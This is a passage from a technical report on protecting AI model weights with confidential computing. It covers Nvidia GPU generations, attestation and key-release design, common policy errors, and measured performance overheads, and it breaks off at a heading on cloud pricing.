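When the GPU is reset between customers, SEC2 deletes the session keys and clears the GPU's memory before the host can access it again. The main processor's key for the virtual machine is also lost when the virtual machine shuts down, so any ciphertext left in main memory can't be decrypted. Confidential computing isn't designed to stop the provider from cutting the power or disconnecting the GPU at any time. Either action would interrupt the company's service but wouldn't give the provider the weights.

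### How Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin differ

An H100 holds 80 GB, far less than the largest models need, so the company has to spread the weights across several GPUs. The GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, often through switch chips. Nvidia's last three GPU generations differ most in how they protect this traffic.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
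|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one protected domain | 1, or exactly 8 in a special mode | Up to 8 | 72 |
| Processor to GPU | Encrypted through a staging buffer | Encrypted through a staging buffer; direct link encryption planned | Encrypted, according to Nvidia |
| GPU to GPU | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted, according to Nvidia |
| HBM | Unencrypted | Encryption not established | Encryption not established |

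According to Nvidia's own documents, Hopper does not encrypt the links between GPUs, though descriptions of it sometimes imply that the links are protected. Its eight-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, gives all eight GPUs and the four switches in a server to a single virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that NVLink traffic remains unencrypted in this mode, and Nvidia's release notes confirm it. Nvidia says that leaving out the encryption improves performance, and that attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. No other customer shares the links, so the danger is limited to someone who can tap the hardware or compromise a switch. The mode may be good enough for a company worried about a rogue administrator, but a company that expects physical attacks should not rely on it.

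Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware. Asad and Grunseid found that one processor core can encrypt at most about 13.9 GB per second, and VentureBeat gives Blackwell's NVLink bandwidth as 1.8 TB per second for each GPU, so encrypting all that traffic in software would take about 130 cores per GPU. In confidential mode, GPUs can no longer use the switches to send the same data to several GPUs at once.

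Software support for protecting several Blackwell GPUs together came later than the chip itself. Nvidia's white paper of August 2025 describes confidential virtual machines with up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but the release notes from the same month allow only one B200 per virtual machine. A user in an Nvidia forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, later reported working eight-GPU systems with a newer driver, and Nvidia now lists eight-GPU protection for both the B200 and the B300. A buyer therefore needs to know a provider's driver and firmware versions as well as the chip.

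It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* says that the B100, a close relative of the B200, introduces this encryption, but the paper was written without access to one for testing. Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of where the system encrypts data does not include HBM, and they did not audit the system's security. Nvidia's white paper describes NVLink encryption as an improvement in Blackwell but does not claim that HBM is encrypted. The release notes claim memory encryption for another Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips sit outside the GPU's package and are easier to reach, but not for the B200. This evidence is inconclusive, but a buyer should assume that the B200 does not encrypt its HBM unless Nvidia confirms in writing that it does.

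Nvidia also plans to replace the staging buffer by letting the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly. Two newer standards, TDISP and IDE, allow the virtual machine to verify a GPU and admit it to its trusted environment, while hardware encrypts the PCIe connection. The processor, the GPU, any PCIe switch between them, the firmware and the drivers must all support this. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained basic support for encrypted PCIe links only in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid still found staging buffers in use on their B200s in June.

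Rubin extends the protection from a server to a rack. The rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, contains 72 GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's own Vera processors. Nvidia calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment and says it is in full production. StorageReview reports that every bus in the rack encrypts its traffic, including the whole NVLink network. These descriptions come from Nvidia and from coverage of its launch, so they are weaker evidence than an independent reconstruction like the one for the H100. Rubin also changes whom the owner of the weights has to trust. With an H100, AMD or Intel protects the main memory and Nvidia protects the GPU. In a Vera Rubin rack, Nvidia makes both processors, so a flaw in its security design could affect the whole path.

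### AWS Nitro and other designs

Nvidia tries to make a hostile administrator's control of the host useless, while Amazon, with its Nitro System, tries to prevent any administrator from having that control. Amazon has moved networking, storage and management from the main processor to separate cards, which leaves a small hypervisor that staff cannot log in to. They manage the servers through a limited set of commands, and Amazon says none of these can read a customer's memory.

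This design doesn't require special security features in the accelerator, so Amazon can use it with any chip. But the model owner still has to trust Amazon, which can update the Nitro software. Even without staff logins, someone could tap the connection between a processor and an accelerator and read the data crossing it, unless the hardware encrypts that connection.

Researchers have also tried to extend a processor's TEE to GPUs that have no confidential mode. Gu and colleagues review several attempts:

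- Graviton (2018) required changes to the part of the GPU that handles commands. Its designers could not modify Nvidia's chips, so they could only test it in emulation.
- HIX (2019) changed the connection between the processor and the GPU, but it did not protect against physical attacks on PCIe or GPU memory.
- SAGE (2023) needed no new hardware. It used a program in an Intel enclave to check the GPU and establish trust in the software running there.
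- Honeycomb (2023) analysed each GPU program before running it, to verify that the program would behave safely.

These projects show that software can make up for some missing hardware features. But a GPU without a built-in identity key cannot sign a statement about itself, and software cannot encrypt a memory bus that lacks the circuits for it. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) surveys such prototypes, and the H100 has since made many of them unnecessary for customers who can rent one. They remain relevant to owners of older GPUs and makers of other accelerators. Researchers have had more freedom with less common chips, such as Graphcore's IPUs, because their hardware is easier to adapt.

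A company with a small model can also run it on the main processor alone, inside a confidential virtual machine, so that the weights never have to cross PCIe. This is too slow for the largest models, but *Confidential LLM Inference* treats it as a serious option and compares its performance with that of GPUs.

### What Google, Amazon and AMD accelerators offer

The choice of accelerator matters because AI developers now use several kinds. OpenAI announced deals with AMD and Broadcom in October 2025 to add other chips to its Nvidia fleet, as elsiejang1 points out.

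elsiejang1's statement that Google's TPUs lack confidential computing comes from a personal newsletter, and Google may have added it since. Google also rents out confidential virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs, so a customer who sees "confidential" in Google's catalogue should check which accelerator it refers to.

Amazon's Trainium runs on servers that use the Nitro System, so the basic protection is Amazon's control over its own staff. A model owner who wants protection comparable to the H100's should ask whether the Trainium chip itself has an identity key, signs an attestation report, and decrypts the weights only after they reach the chip.

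On the main processor's side of the connection, AMD's SEV-TIO lets a confidential virtual machine admit a verified device and give it direct access to private memory. The device must support the same standards, and a server with a suitable AMD processor doesn't necessarily have a suitable AMD accelerator. The owner therefore needs evidence for the specific accelerator model, such as a sample attestation report and a list of the links the accelerator encrypts.

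### How far the protection reaches beyond one server

Eight B200s can serve a model with a trillion one-byte weights. Asad and Grunseid give the usable memory of one B200 as 183 GB, so eight have about 1.46 TB, enough for the weights and the data the model needs during conversations. Eight H100s have only 640 GB, so a company could serve the same model on them only if it stored the weights at lower precision, such as four bits each, and accepted unencrypted traffic between the GPUs.

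Training needs much more memory because the GPUs also have to store the corrections they calculate for each weight and a running record of past corrections. In a common setup, this and the weights themselves take about 16 bytes per weight, or 16 TB for a trillion weights. Storing that much would fill 11 servers with eight B200s each, and developers use thousands of chips to finish in a reasonable time. These chips have to exchange their results continually.

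Ordinary training clusters use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read a GPU's memory directly and send the data to a GPU in another server. The network card is outside the TEE, so giving it direct access would defeat the protection. In its August 2025 release notes, Nvidia lists the feature as incompatible with confidential mode. Without it, each GPU has to encrypt its data and pass it through the staging buffer to the virtual machine, which encrypts the data again for the network. The receiving server then reverses these steps.

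The staging buffer limits how fast data can enter or leave a GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second for each GPU, or 80 GB per second for a server with eight if all of them reach that speed at once. A model with 70 billion weights produces about 140 GB of corrections in each round of training, at two bytes per weight. Moving them out of one server's GPUs would take about 1.75 seconds, and moving the combined result back in would take just as long. Training repeats this many thousands of times. Developers can reduce the traffic or overlap some of it with computation, but the example shows why protecting each server separately isn't enough to make confidential training practical at large scale. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers, which they describe as structurally harder in confidential mode.

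A Vera Rubin rack moves this boundary outwards but does not remove it. If all its links work as Nvidia describes, 72 GPUs can exchange data inside one protected domain without staging buffers between them. A training run on 10,000 GPUs would still need 139 racks. The racks communicate over InfiniBand or Ethernet, which are outside the NVLink network that Nvidia's rack-scale claim covers. Traffic between racks therefore needs its own encryption that is fast enough to keep the GPUs busy, and each rack needs a way to verify the others before it sends them anything. The standards that will let a GPU read private memory directly could in principle also admit a network card to the trusted environment, but the company would then have to trust the card too.

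Serving a model is easier to scale, because each server or rack can hold a complete copy and answer questions independently. Nvidia supports this with a design for confidential containers, which are packaged programs that run inside TEEs. Its *Release Notes* describe the design as working with Kubernetes, the standard software for managing programs across many machines. The company serving the model can add capacity by starting more protected copies, but each new copy needs the key to the weights, and the key service has to check each machine before releasing the key.

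## Releasing the decryption key only to a verified machine

A cloud provider can copy an encrypted weights file but can't run the model without the decryption key, so the safety of the weights depends on who gets the key. Suppose the company renting the server starts with a model of 70 billion weights, which at one byte each fits in the 80 GB of a single H100. The company encrypts the weights, builds a program to load them, and waits for the provider to start a TEE. It sends the key only after checking signed evidence from the main processor and the GPU.

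### Encrypting the weights and wrapping the key

The company generates a random key, encrypts the 70 GB file with it, and uploads the result to the provider's storage. It then *wraps* this key, or encrypts it with a second key that stays inside a key management service (KMS), a system that stores keys and uses them on request without revealing them. The wrapped key can be stored next to the weights file, since only the KMS can unwrap it. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, reading the weights now requires permission from the KMS rather than knowledge of a key.

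They also warn that weights are large enough to exceed a cipher's safe limits. AES-GCM, the method that protects data on its way to the GPU, can encrypt at most about 69 GB as a single message. The company therefore has to split its file into at least two pieces, and a one-terabyte file would need at least 15. Each piece needs its own starting value for the cipher's counter.

The encrypted file is still worth protecting, because a thief can keep a copy until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher. Changing the key later does not protect a copy that was already stolen.

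### Building a loader that others can check

The *loader* is the program inside the TEE that decrypts the weights, passes them to the GPU and answers prompts. The provider can read the loader's files before they start, so the company can't hide a key or any other secret in them. The loader also has to be generic, with the model's architecture arriving encrypted alongside the weights. One loader can therefore serve many models and rarely needs to change, so a thorough audit of it stays useful for a long time.

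The model owner wants to be sure that the loader doesn't leak weights, and the provider and users want to be sure it doesn't leak prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that all three must be able to audit the source code. If the code is shared-source, the model owner and the provider own it jointly and can both read it. If it is open source, users and everyone else can read it too.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is less demanding. It states that the parties can usually agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network paths and logging rules without full access to each other's code, though high-assurance deployments may still call for source review or an outside audit. Such an agreement may be enough to protect weights if the company wrote the loader itself. It protects users less well because, according to the same document, the design doesn't stop a malicious program supplied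 by the model's owner.

Even if the parties have read the loader's source code, the program that runs may not match it. A *reproducible build* lets them check. One party compiles the loader and publishes the result, the others compile the same source, and all of them confirm that the outputs are identical to the last byte. The usual build has three stages (compiling the program, assembling a container image, and packaging the image for the TEE), and even a recorded timestamp at any stage can make the outputs differ. If the parties can't make the build reproducible, they can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with the source, or rely on a third party that builds the loader and publishes evidence about it.

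The company should repeat the build on a second, separate machine even if it wrote every line itself. An attacker who controls its build server could add code that leaks the weights, and the company would then approve the hash of the malicious version. Both machines need trustworthy tools, because two builds with the same corrupted compiler will match. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk about enclave build tools that were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. They also advise starting from an empty container image and adding only the libraries the loader needs.

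Once the company is satisfied, it registers the loader's expected measurements and writes a policy that lets the KMS release the key only to a TEE whose measurements match.

### Starting the TEE and gathering evidence

The provider now sets the GPU to confidential mode and launches a confidential virtual machine from the company's image. The main processor measures what it starts. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists changes that should each lead to a refusal, including a different virtual firmware, kernel, disk image or launch policy, or a change in the number or type of virtual processors. If the provider adds two virtual processors, even to help the company, the machine will not receive the key until the company approves the new measurement.

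Inside the TEE, the loader creates a temporary public and private key. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message that only the private key, which stays in the TEE, can decrypt. The loader then requests a fresh challenge from the company's key service. The main processor signs a report containing its measurements, the challenge and the public key. The GPU signs another report containing its measurements and the challenge.

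The loader's public key has to be inside the signed report. If the loader sent it separately, a hostile host could attach its own public key to the genuine report, and the key service would encrypt the weights' decryption key in a form the host could read.

The key service needs both the processor's report and the GPU's. Intel, which runs an attestation service called Trust Authority, says that a GPU's TEE depends on the processor's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data passing between them. A check of the GPU alone could succeed even if the loader were decrypting the weights in ordinary main memory, where the host can read them.

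### Following Nvidia's five certificates

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The company can't know in advance the key of every GPU it might rent, so it relies on a chain of certificates that leads from the GPU's report to a key it already trusts. Gu and colleagues extracted this chain from an H100 and found five certificates.

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Role |
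|---|---|---|
| Root | Its own stored copy | Nvidia's highest key, which signs its own certificate |
| Model | Nvidia's driver | Intermediate link |
| Provisioner | Nvidia's driver | Vouches for the identities of individual GPUs |
| Device identity | The GPU | Identifies one GPU by the key fixed in it at manufacture |
| Attestation | The GPU | Contains the public key for checking the GPU's report |

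The device identity key signs the attestation certificate. The GPU derives the attestation key by combining its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware, so the key depends on both the chip and its firmware.

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier ignores it and uses a stored copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false chain ending in its own root. The verifier checks the signatures from the device identity certificate up to the root, and checks with an online Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. It then uses the attestation certificate to check the signature on the report.

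The company can run the verifier on its own machines or send the evidence to Nvidia's attestation service. The local verifier also depends on Nvidia, because it contacts Nvidia for revocation checks and reference values, as NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows. CENSUS, a security company, tested attestation with Intel and Nvidia tools and found that the core steps worked as expected. It also found that outsiders cannot verify the firmware the checks depend on, and that the way the reports are signed concentrates trust in the vendors. A valid certificate chain shows that a genuine Nvidia key signed the report, but not whether someone has extracted that key from its chip to forge attestations.

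### Comparing 64 measurements with published values

The GPU's report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board. According to Gu and colleagues, the verifier uses these versions to download two reference files from Nvidia, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. Each file is signed and has its own certificate chain, which the verifier checks against another stored root certificate. The verifier then compares each record with the allowed values in the files, and the GPU fails verification if any record doesn't match.

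The files give the records generic names such as "Measurement_9", so a company can learn that record 9 is wrong without learning what it measures. This makes a failure hard to diagnose and makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much of the GPU the 64 records cover.

A match shows that the GPU is running what Nvidia published for the version it reports. An old version with a known flaw can match its reference file and will pass unless Nvidia has revoked it, so the company should keep its own list of acceptable versions. This is easy because the verifier outputs the driver and VBIOS versions as well as the overall result, according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*.

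In the example, the verifier reports driver 550.90.07 and VBIOS 96.00.9F.00.01, both on the company's list. The challenge field is "true", and the measurements field, `measres`, is "success". The processor's report also matches the expected measurements of the virtual machine and loader.

### Sealing the key and recording the release

The KMS now decrypts the weights' key and re-encrypts it with the public key from the processor's report. The host passes the encrypted key to the TEE but can't decrypt it. The loader uses its private key to decrypt the weights' key, then decrypts the 70 GB of weights in protected memory. Nvidia's CUDA software encrypts the weights again before they pass to the GPU through the staging buffer, which the host can read.

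In the container design that NVIDIA describes, a key broker receives the request and sends the evidence to an attestation service, which gets the expected hashes from a reference value service. If the evidence passes, the broker gives the virtual machine a token to exchange for the key. Dividing the work among these services makes the reference values easy to overlook, but anyone who can edit them can add the hash of a malicious loader and have the key sent to it. The company therefore has to guard those values as carefully as the key.

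The key service also logs the release. A useful entry records the time, the challenge, the measurements, the GPU's identity and the decision, so that the company can later match every release to a server it meant to start. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs the key. This would suit a few servers that run for months, but would be awkward for a popular service that starts new copies automatically as demand rises.

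### A refusal after a firmware mismatch

A month later, the provider restarts the server after maintenance. The loader creates new temporary keys and requests a new challenge. The processor's report passes. The GPU's certificates are valid, its report contains the right challenge, and the version numbers haven't changed. But the hash in record 9 doesn't match any of the values Nvidia published for those versions, so `measres` reads "fail".

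The key service refuses the request and logs the number of the failed record. The virtual machine may keep running, but it has only ciphertext, so the model stays offline. The company can start a replacement on another server, because the same encrypted file works on any machine that passes the checks.

The cause may be harmless. For example, a GPU can fail on one record after a reboot and pass again after a full stop and start. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to check that they have the right driver and VBIOS versions and that the reference file was not corrupted or altered in transit. If the failure continues, they should stop using those versions and report the problem to Nvidia and the machine's owner. The company should not add the new hash to its accepted values just to restore service, because if an attacker had altered the firmware, this would approve the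 attacker's version.

If the provider had instead installed a newer official VBIOS, the verifier would have downloaded the reference file for that version, and all 64 records could have matched. Only the company's own list of versions would have stopped the release of the key. A provider that updates firmware often should therefore give customers notice, so they can review the new version before the old one is no longer available.

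### Where to put the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three places for the KMS.

| Location | Gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own KMS | Easiest to set up, and may already support the provider's TEEs | The provider, or a thief with the owner's cloud account, can get around the policy |
| A machine that the model owner controls | Neither the provider nor a stolen cloud account can change the policy | The owner must secure the service and its network connection, and check attestations correctly |
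| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected hardware | Difficult to build, and the key may be lost if the TEE stops |

In their example of the first risk, an attacker steals a model owner's administrator account at AWS. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and looks up which key protects them. The key's policy allows only the approved TEE to use it, but an administrator can edit the policy. The attacker adds a line granting themselves access, asks the KMS to decrypt, and gets the weights. The theft bypasses the TEE and its attestation, which both work correctly throughout.

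The company could require two people to approve policy changes and could set an alarm for any edit. This would make a stolen account less useful, but it wouldn't protect against the provider, which runs the machines that enforce the policy. The company's threat model assumes that the key service is somewhere the provider can't reach, so the company can't use the provider's own KMS.

A KMS on the company's own machine satisfies this assumption, but writing one takes serious engineering. If the company's code checks signatures incorrectly, it may accept a report from a machine with no TEE. Commercial products can take over much of this work. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a validated set-up in which products from the security company Fortanix handle attestation and key release for servers with AMD processors and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. The company would then have to trust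 Fortanix's code instead of its own.

Only the third location meets RAND's SL4 condition that the key originate in the TEE and stay there. However, some TEEs based on virtual machines lack permanent storage or a reliable source of secret random numbers. One solution is to leave the TEE running and keep the key in its encrypted memory. A power failure would then erase the key, and an owner who had deleted every other copy of the weights would lose the model. Several TEEs in different buildings could hold the same key and pass it to replacement TEEs after checking their attestations, but this would make the system more complicated.

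The choice of who runs the KMS matters most when the customer owns the server. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider loads its keys and policy into an on-premises KMS. If the customer is a bank and its own staff administer that KMS, they control the check meant to keep the weights from them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that the assurance fails whenever anyone but the model owner controls a KMS protected only by software policies. *Trust & Threat Model* likewise lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that NVIDIA's design does not stop. The model provider should therefore either run the KMS itself or put it in a TEE on the bank's premises and check it from outside. If the provider runs the KMS, the bank's model can restart only when the provider's service is available.

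### Errors that leave every signature valid

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe most of these errors. Each one puts the weights at risk even if the hardware is genuine and its signatures are correct.

| Error | What an attacker can do | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The policy accepts a TEE in debug mode | Inspect the loader while it handles the weights | A test machine in debug mode receives the key |
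| The policy also lets an ordinary account decrypt | Use that account without any TEE | The log contains decryptions with no attestation |
| Too many people can edit the policy | Take over one of their accounts and add a rule | The audit log contains unexplained edits |
| The policy still accepts a retired loader | Start the old loader and exploit its known flaw | The log contains releases to an old measurement |
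| The key service doesn't check the challenge | Present an old report | A repeated report succeeds in a test |
| The loader doesn't check the key service's certificate | Impersonate the key service and send the loader false data | The loader accepts a fake key service in a test |
| The build server has added malicious code | Get the weights from an approved loader | An independent build gives a different hash |
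| A helper program outside the TEE handles decrypted weights | Read them there | A map of the data's path shows weights leaving the TEE |

When a company installs a new version of its loader to fix a bug, the old version's hash remains valid until someone removes it from the policy, which is easy to forget. An attacker who controls the host can start the old version on a genuine chip, pass attestation, receive the key and then exploit the bug. The company therefore has to delete the old hash as part of every security update.

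Attestation can also cover less than the company assumes. In *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, Confidential AI describes this problem in its own version of Kubernetes. Each confidential virtual machine runs a whole node, which hosts many containers. The attestation covers the software present at launch, but the containers start later, so two containers running different programs present the same evidence. With launch measurements alone, either could fetch the other's secrets. Confidential AI's fix identifies each workload and ties that identity to the attestation. The identity includes the program's start-up settings, because a setting might make a harmless program write its memory to a log. An approved program with different settings therefore doesn't get the key.

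The company can find many of these errors before it risks the real key. NVIDIA recommends testing with a key that protects nothing valuable. The approved machine should receive the key, while a machine with an unapproved image, an altered launch or a GPU in the wrong mode should not. For each test, the company keeps the verifier's decision and the log entry. The tests that should end in refusal are more informative, because a key service that approves every request would also pass the test with the approved machine. The company can add its own tests for a retired loader, a repeated report and a second container on the same node.

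### The Weight Custody Manifest

A model owner that supplies many data centres would benefit from writing its conditions once, in a form that every key service can read. OPAQUE published a standard intended for this purpose, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. Help Net Security reports that the release consists of a developer-preview specification, a Python toolkit and 91 public tests.

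The exchange closely follows the procedure above. A key broker checks the evidence and seals the key. GPU attestation is optional in the manifest, but an owner whose weights will run on a GPU should require it.

The reference code passes all 91 of its tests, with 32 at the first of four levels, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. The tests check the code's logic using made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with artificial evidence and a placeholder key. Passing the tests therefore shows that the code follows the protocol, but provides no evidence about a provider's servers. The owner of the weights needs a separate test on the machine where they will run.

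OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on confidential AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It says two independent builds of the toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files, as a reproducible build should. These are the vendor's claims about its own standard, and other companies would have to repeat the runs to confirm them.

The standard also allows a builder to withdraw access if the conditions change. This is simple if the machine has not yet received the key, but once it is running, the decrypted weights are in its memory and the broker cannot take them back by refusing the next request. The loader would have to request renewed permission at intervals and erase the weights if it received none. The builder would have to audit that part of the loader too, and choose an interval short enough to be useful but long enough that a brief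 network failure doesn't shut down the service. A regulator could also use this arrangement as a licence to run the model.

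## Measuring what the protection costs

The company's server now has its key and can answer prompts, but it processes fewer of them per second than it would without protection. Published measurements of this loss range from under 1 percent to nearly 40 percent. The loss comes from delays in communication between the main processor and the GPU, and between GPUs, so it depends on how often a workload communicates and how well the serving software handles the delays. The GPU's arithmetic is barely affected. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that confidential mode slowed large matrix multiplications on an Nvidia B300 by only 0.2 percent.

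### Where the time goes

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. In each step, the serving program submits work to the GPU, the GPU computes the next token for every conversation in the current batch, and the new tokens return to the main processor. On a B200 GPU, Asad and Grunseid found that submitting one piece of work took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it.

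This delay adds up because each step contains many submissions. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, needs about 185 per step in the popular serving program vLLM, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds. With eight conversations in the batch, the measured step time rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, close to the prediction, and throughput fell by a third.

If confidential mode adds d milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes t, throughput falls by the fraction d/(t + d). A delay of 2.28 milliseconds reduces throughput by 34 percent when a step takes 4.51 milliseconds, 10 percent when it takes 20, and 4 percent when it takes 50. Large batches and large models lose less throughput because the GPU spends longer computing in each step. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that on an H200 running a Llama model with eight billion weights, the penalty shrank steadily as the batch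 size rose from 1 to 64.

A mixture-of-experts model can have a large file but short computation steps, because it uses only some of its weights for each token. It also needs extra communication to send tokens to the right experts. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured losses of 13 to 14 percent for two ordinary models and 25 to 28 percent for two mixture-of-experts models.

Bulk transfers also slow down. Yin and Wang measured a drop from 55 to 11 GB per second between the main processor and a B300 GPU. The slowdown matters little while the weights stay in GPU memory, but some services save GPU memory by moving data from earlier conversations to main memory and fetching it back when needed. In one test of this arrangement, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds.

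### What better serving software recovers

Serving programs usually copy finished tokens back to the main processor while the GPU starts the next step. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program, so the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 34 to 39 percent for Qwen3-8B on unmodified SGLang, another widely used serving program. At 64 simultaneous requests, the GPU was busy 57 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent without protection.

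The main remedy is to give the copying to a separate worker thread so the rest of the program can continue. With this and related patches, a model of 72 billion weights on one B200 lost less than 1 percent of its performance in most tests and 6.5 percent in the worst one. Another remedy is a CUDA graph, which records a long sequence of GPU operations and submits them at once. In a synthetic test, capturing the whole step this way cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

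Yin and Wang turned off vLLM's overlapping scheduler on a B300 with 128 simultaneous requests, which raised protected throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection. The scheduler improves performance on an ordinary server, so a company that copies its usual configuration to a confidential one may make the loss worse. Yin and Wang also tried a worker thread and reported that it closed up to 92 percent of the gap between protected and unprotected throughput. However, their table shows protected throughput rising from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 without protection. The higher figure is 92 percent of unprotected throughput, but the increase closes only about half of the gap.

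The two teams disagree about the main cause. Asad and Grunseid blame the delay that comes with each submission, while Yin and Wang trace 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost in their profile to 1,138 small copies into GPU memory. They used different models and chips, so each team may be right about its own set-up. Communicating less often and in larger pieces helps in both cases.

Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the worker thread was not yet standard in released serving programs. A company should therefore ask which version its provider runs and whether that version includes the thread.

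### Converting a slowdown into machines

If protection reduces throughput by a fraction L, the company needs 1/(1 − L) times as many machines to serve the same demand. A 2 percent loss requires about 2 percent more machines, but a 20 percent loss requires 25 percent more, and a 39 percent loss requires 64 percent more.

Before using this formula, readers should check how a study calculated its percentage. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports that throughput "drops" by 17.7 percent for Mistral-7B and 21.1 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it divides the difference by the protected throughput. Relative to unprotected throughput, Mistral-7B lost 15.0 percent, falling from 1,458.65 to 1,239.26 tokens per second, and the Qwen model lost 17.5 percent. The published figures are already the extra capacity needed. Applying the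 formula to them would give 21.5 and 26.7 percent and lead a reader to buy too many machines.

The table puts the main results on the same basis, with losses measured against the unprotected server.

| Who measured | Model and GPU | Load and software | Throughput loss | Extra machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, one H100 | 10 requests per second | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, one H100 | 5 requests per second | 17.5% | 21.1% |
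| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Llama2 7B, one H100 | Various batch and input sizes, vLLM | 4.4–7.5% | 4.6–8.1% |
| Yin and Wang | Qwen3.6-27B, one B300 | 128 at once, default vLLM | 21.5% | 27.4% |
| Yin and Wang | Same | Same, overlapping scheduler off in the protected run | 9.2% | 10.2% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, one B200 | 16 to 64 at once, unpatched SGLang | 34–39% | 52–64% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | 32 at once, patched SGLang | 2.8–3.6% | 2.9–3.7% |
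| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B, B300 server | 4 to 256 at once, patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% | 1.0–8.1% |

### Why the results differ and which to use

NVIDIA advertises performance of "up to 98%" of an unprotected system. Its table shows losses that small at some loads and larger losses at others. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, the average loss over seven load levels was 4.9 percent, and the worst was 7.5 percent, at 128 simultaneous requests. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, the average loss was 2.8 percent. NVIDIA ran the comparison without an SGLang option that can speed up communication between GPUs, so a company that normally uses that option might lose more performance.

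When several GPUs share a model, the loss also depends on the length of the answers. The GPUs exchange much more encrypted data while reading the prompt than while generating each token of the answer, so a longer answer spreads the prompt's overhead over more tokens. For MiniMax-M2.7, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4 percent with 256-token answers and 1.1 percent with 2,048-token answers. Using fewer GPUs also reduces the traffic. The same model lost about 1.5 percent on four B200s and about 3 percent on eight, and the four delivered 94 percent of the throughput of the eight. For this model, the company would save far more by renting four GPUs instead of eight than by reducing the encryption overhead.

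A newer GPU does not necessarily reduce the loss. Yin and Wang found that the same workload lost about 10 percent on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26 percent on the much faster B300, because the computation took less time while the communication delays remained. Their B300 figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

The study by Wang and colleagues is the best guide for a company that rents one H100 from Google Cloud and hasn't tuned its software. They advise reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity at first, then testing with real traffic. In their tests, the larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, lost more performance than Mistral-7B, which seems to contradict the rule about large models. The reason may be that Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts that uses only about three billion weights per token, fewer than Mistral-7B, but they did not profile the server to find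 the cause.

A company running patched software on Blackwell can start from the results from NVIDIA or from Asad and Grunseid. Both have an interest in reporting low overhead, since NVIDIA sells the chips and Asad and Grunseid's company works on confidential AI. Their results broadly agree, and both teams publish their software versions, so a customer can repeat the tests.

*Confidential LLM Inference* measured throughput losses under 10 percent for a small model running without a GPU in confidential virtual machines on Intel processors, provided the model fitted in one processor's memory. At small batch sizes, a confidential H100 GPU cost up to twice as much per million tokens as the processor alone. The processor's cost advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128, or at smaller batch sizes when prompts were long. A model with 70 billion weights exceeded the study's limit of 200 milliseconds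 per token on the processor.

### Training costs more

Training requires the GPUs to exchange much more data. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that one training step of a model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 without, an increase of 13 percent. A mixture-of-experts model of similar size took 11 percent longer with protection. Storing numbers in eight bits, which normally speeds up training, increased the slowdown for the 41-billion-weight model to 24 percent, because encrypted communication took up a larger share of each step.

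These results are much better than those Lee, Wang and colleagues reported in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025). They trained GPT-2-XL on four protected GPUs, and training ran 3.03 times slower than without protection, even after they combined small messages into larger ones. Blackwell's hardware encryption between GPUs probably explains much of the improvement, though the models and training methods also differ. Neither figure covers training across several servers.

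### What cloud providers charge

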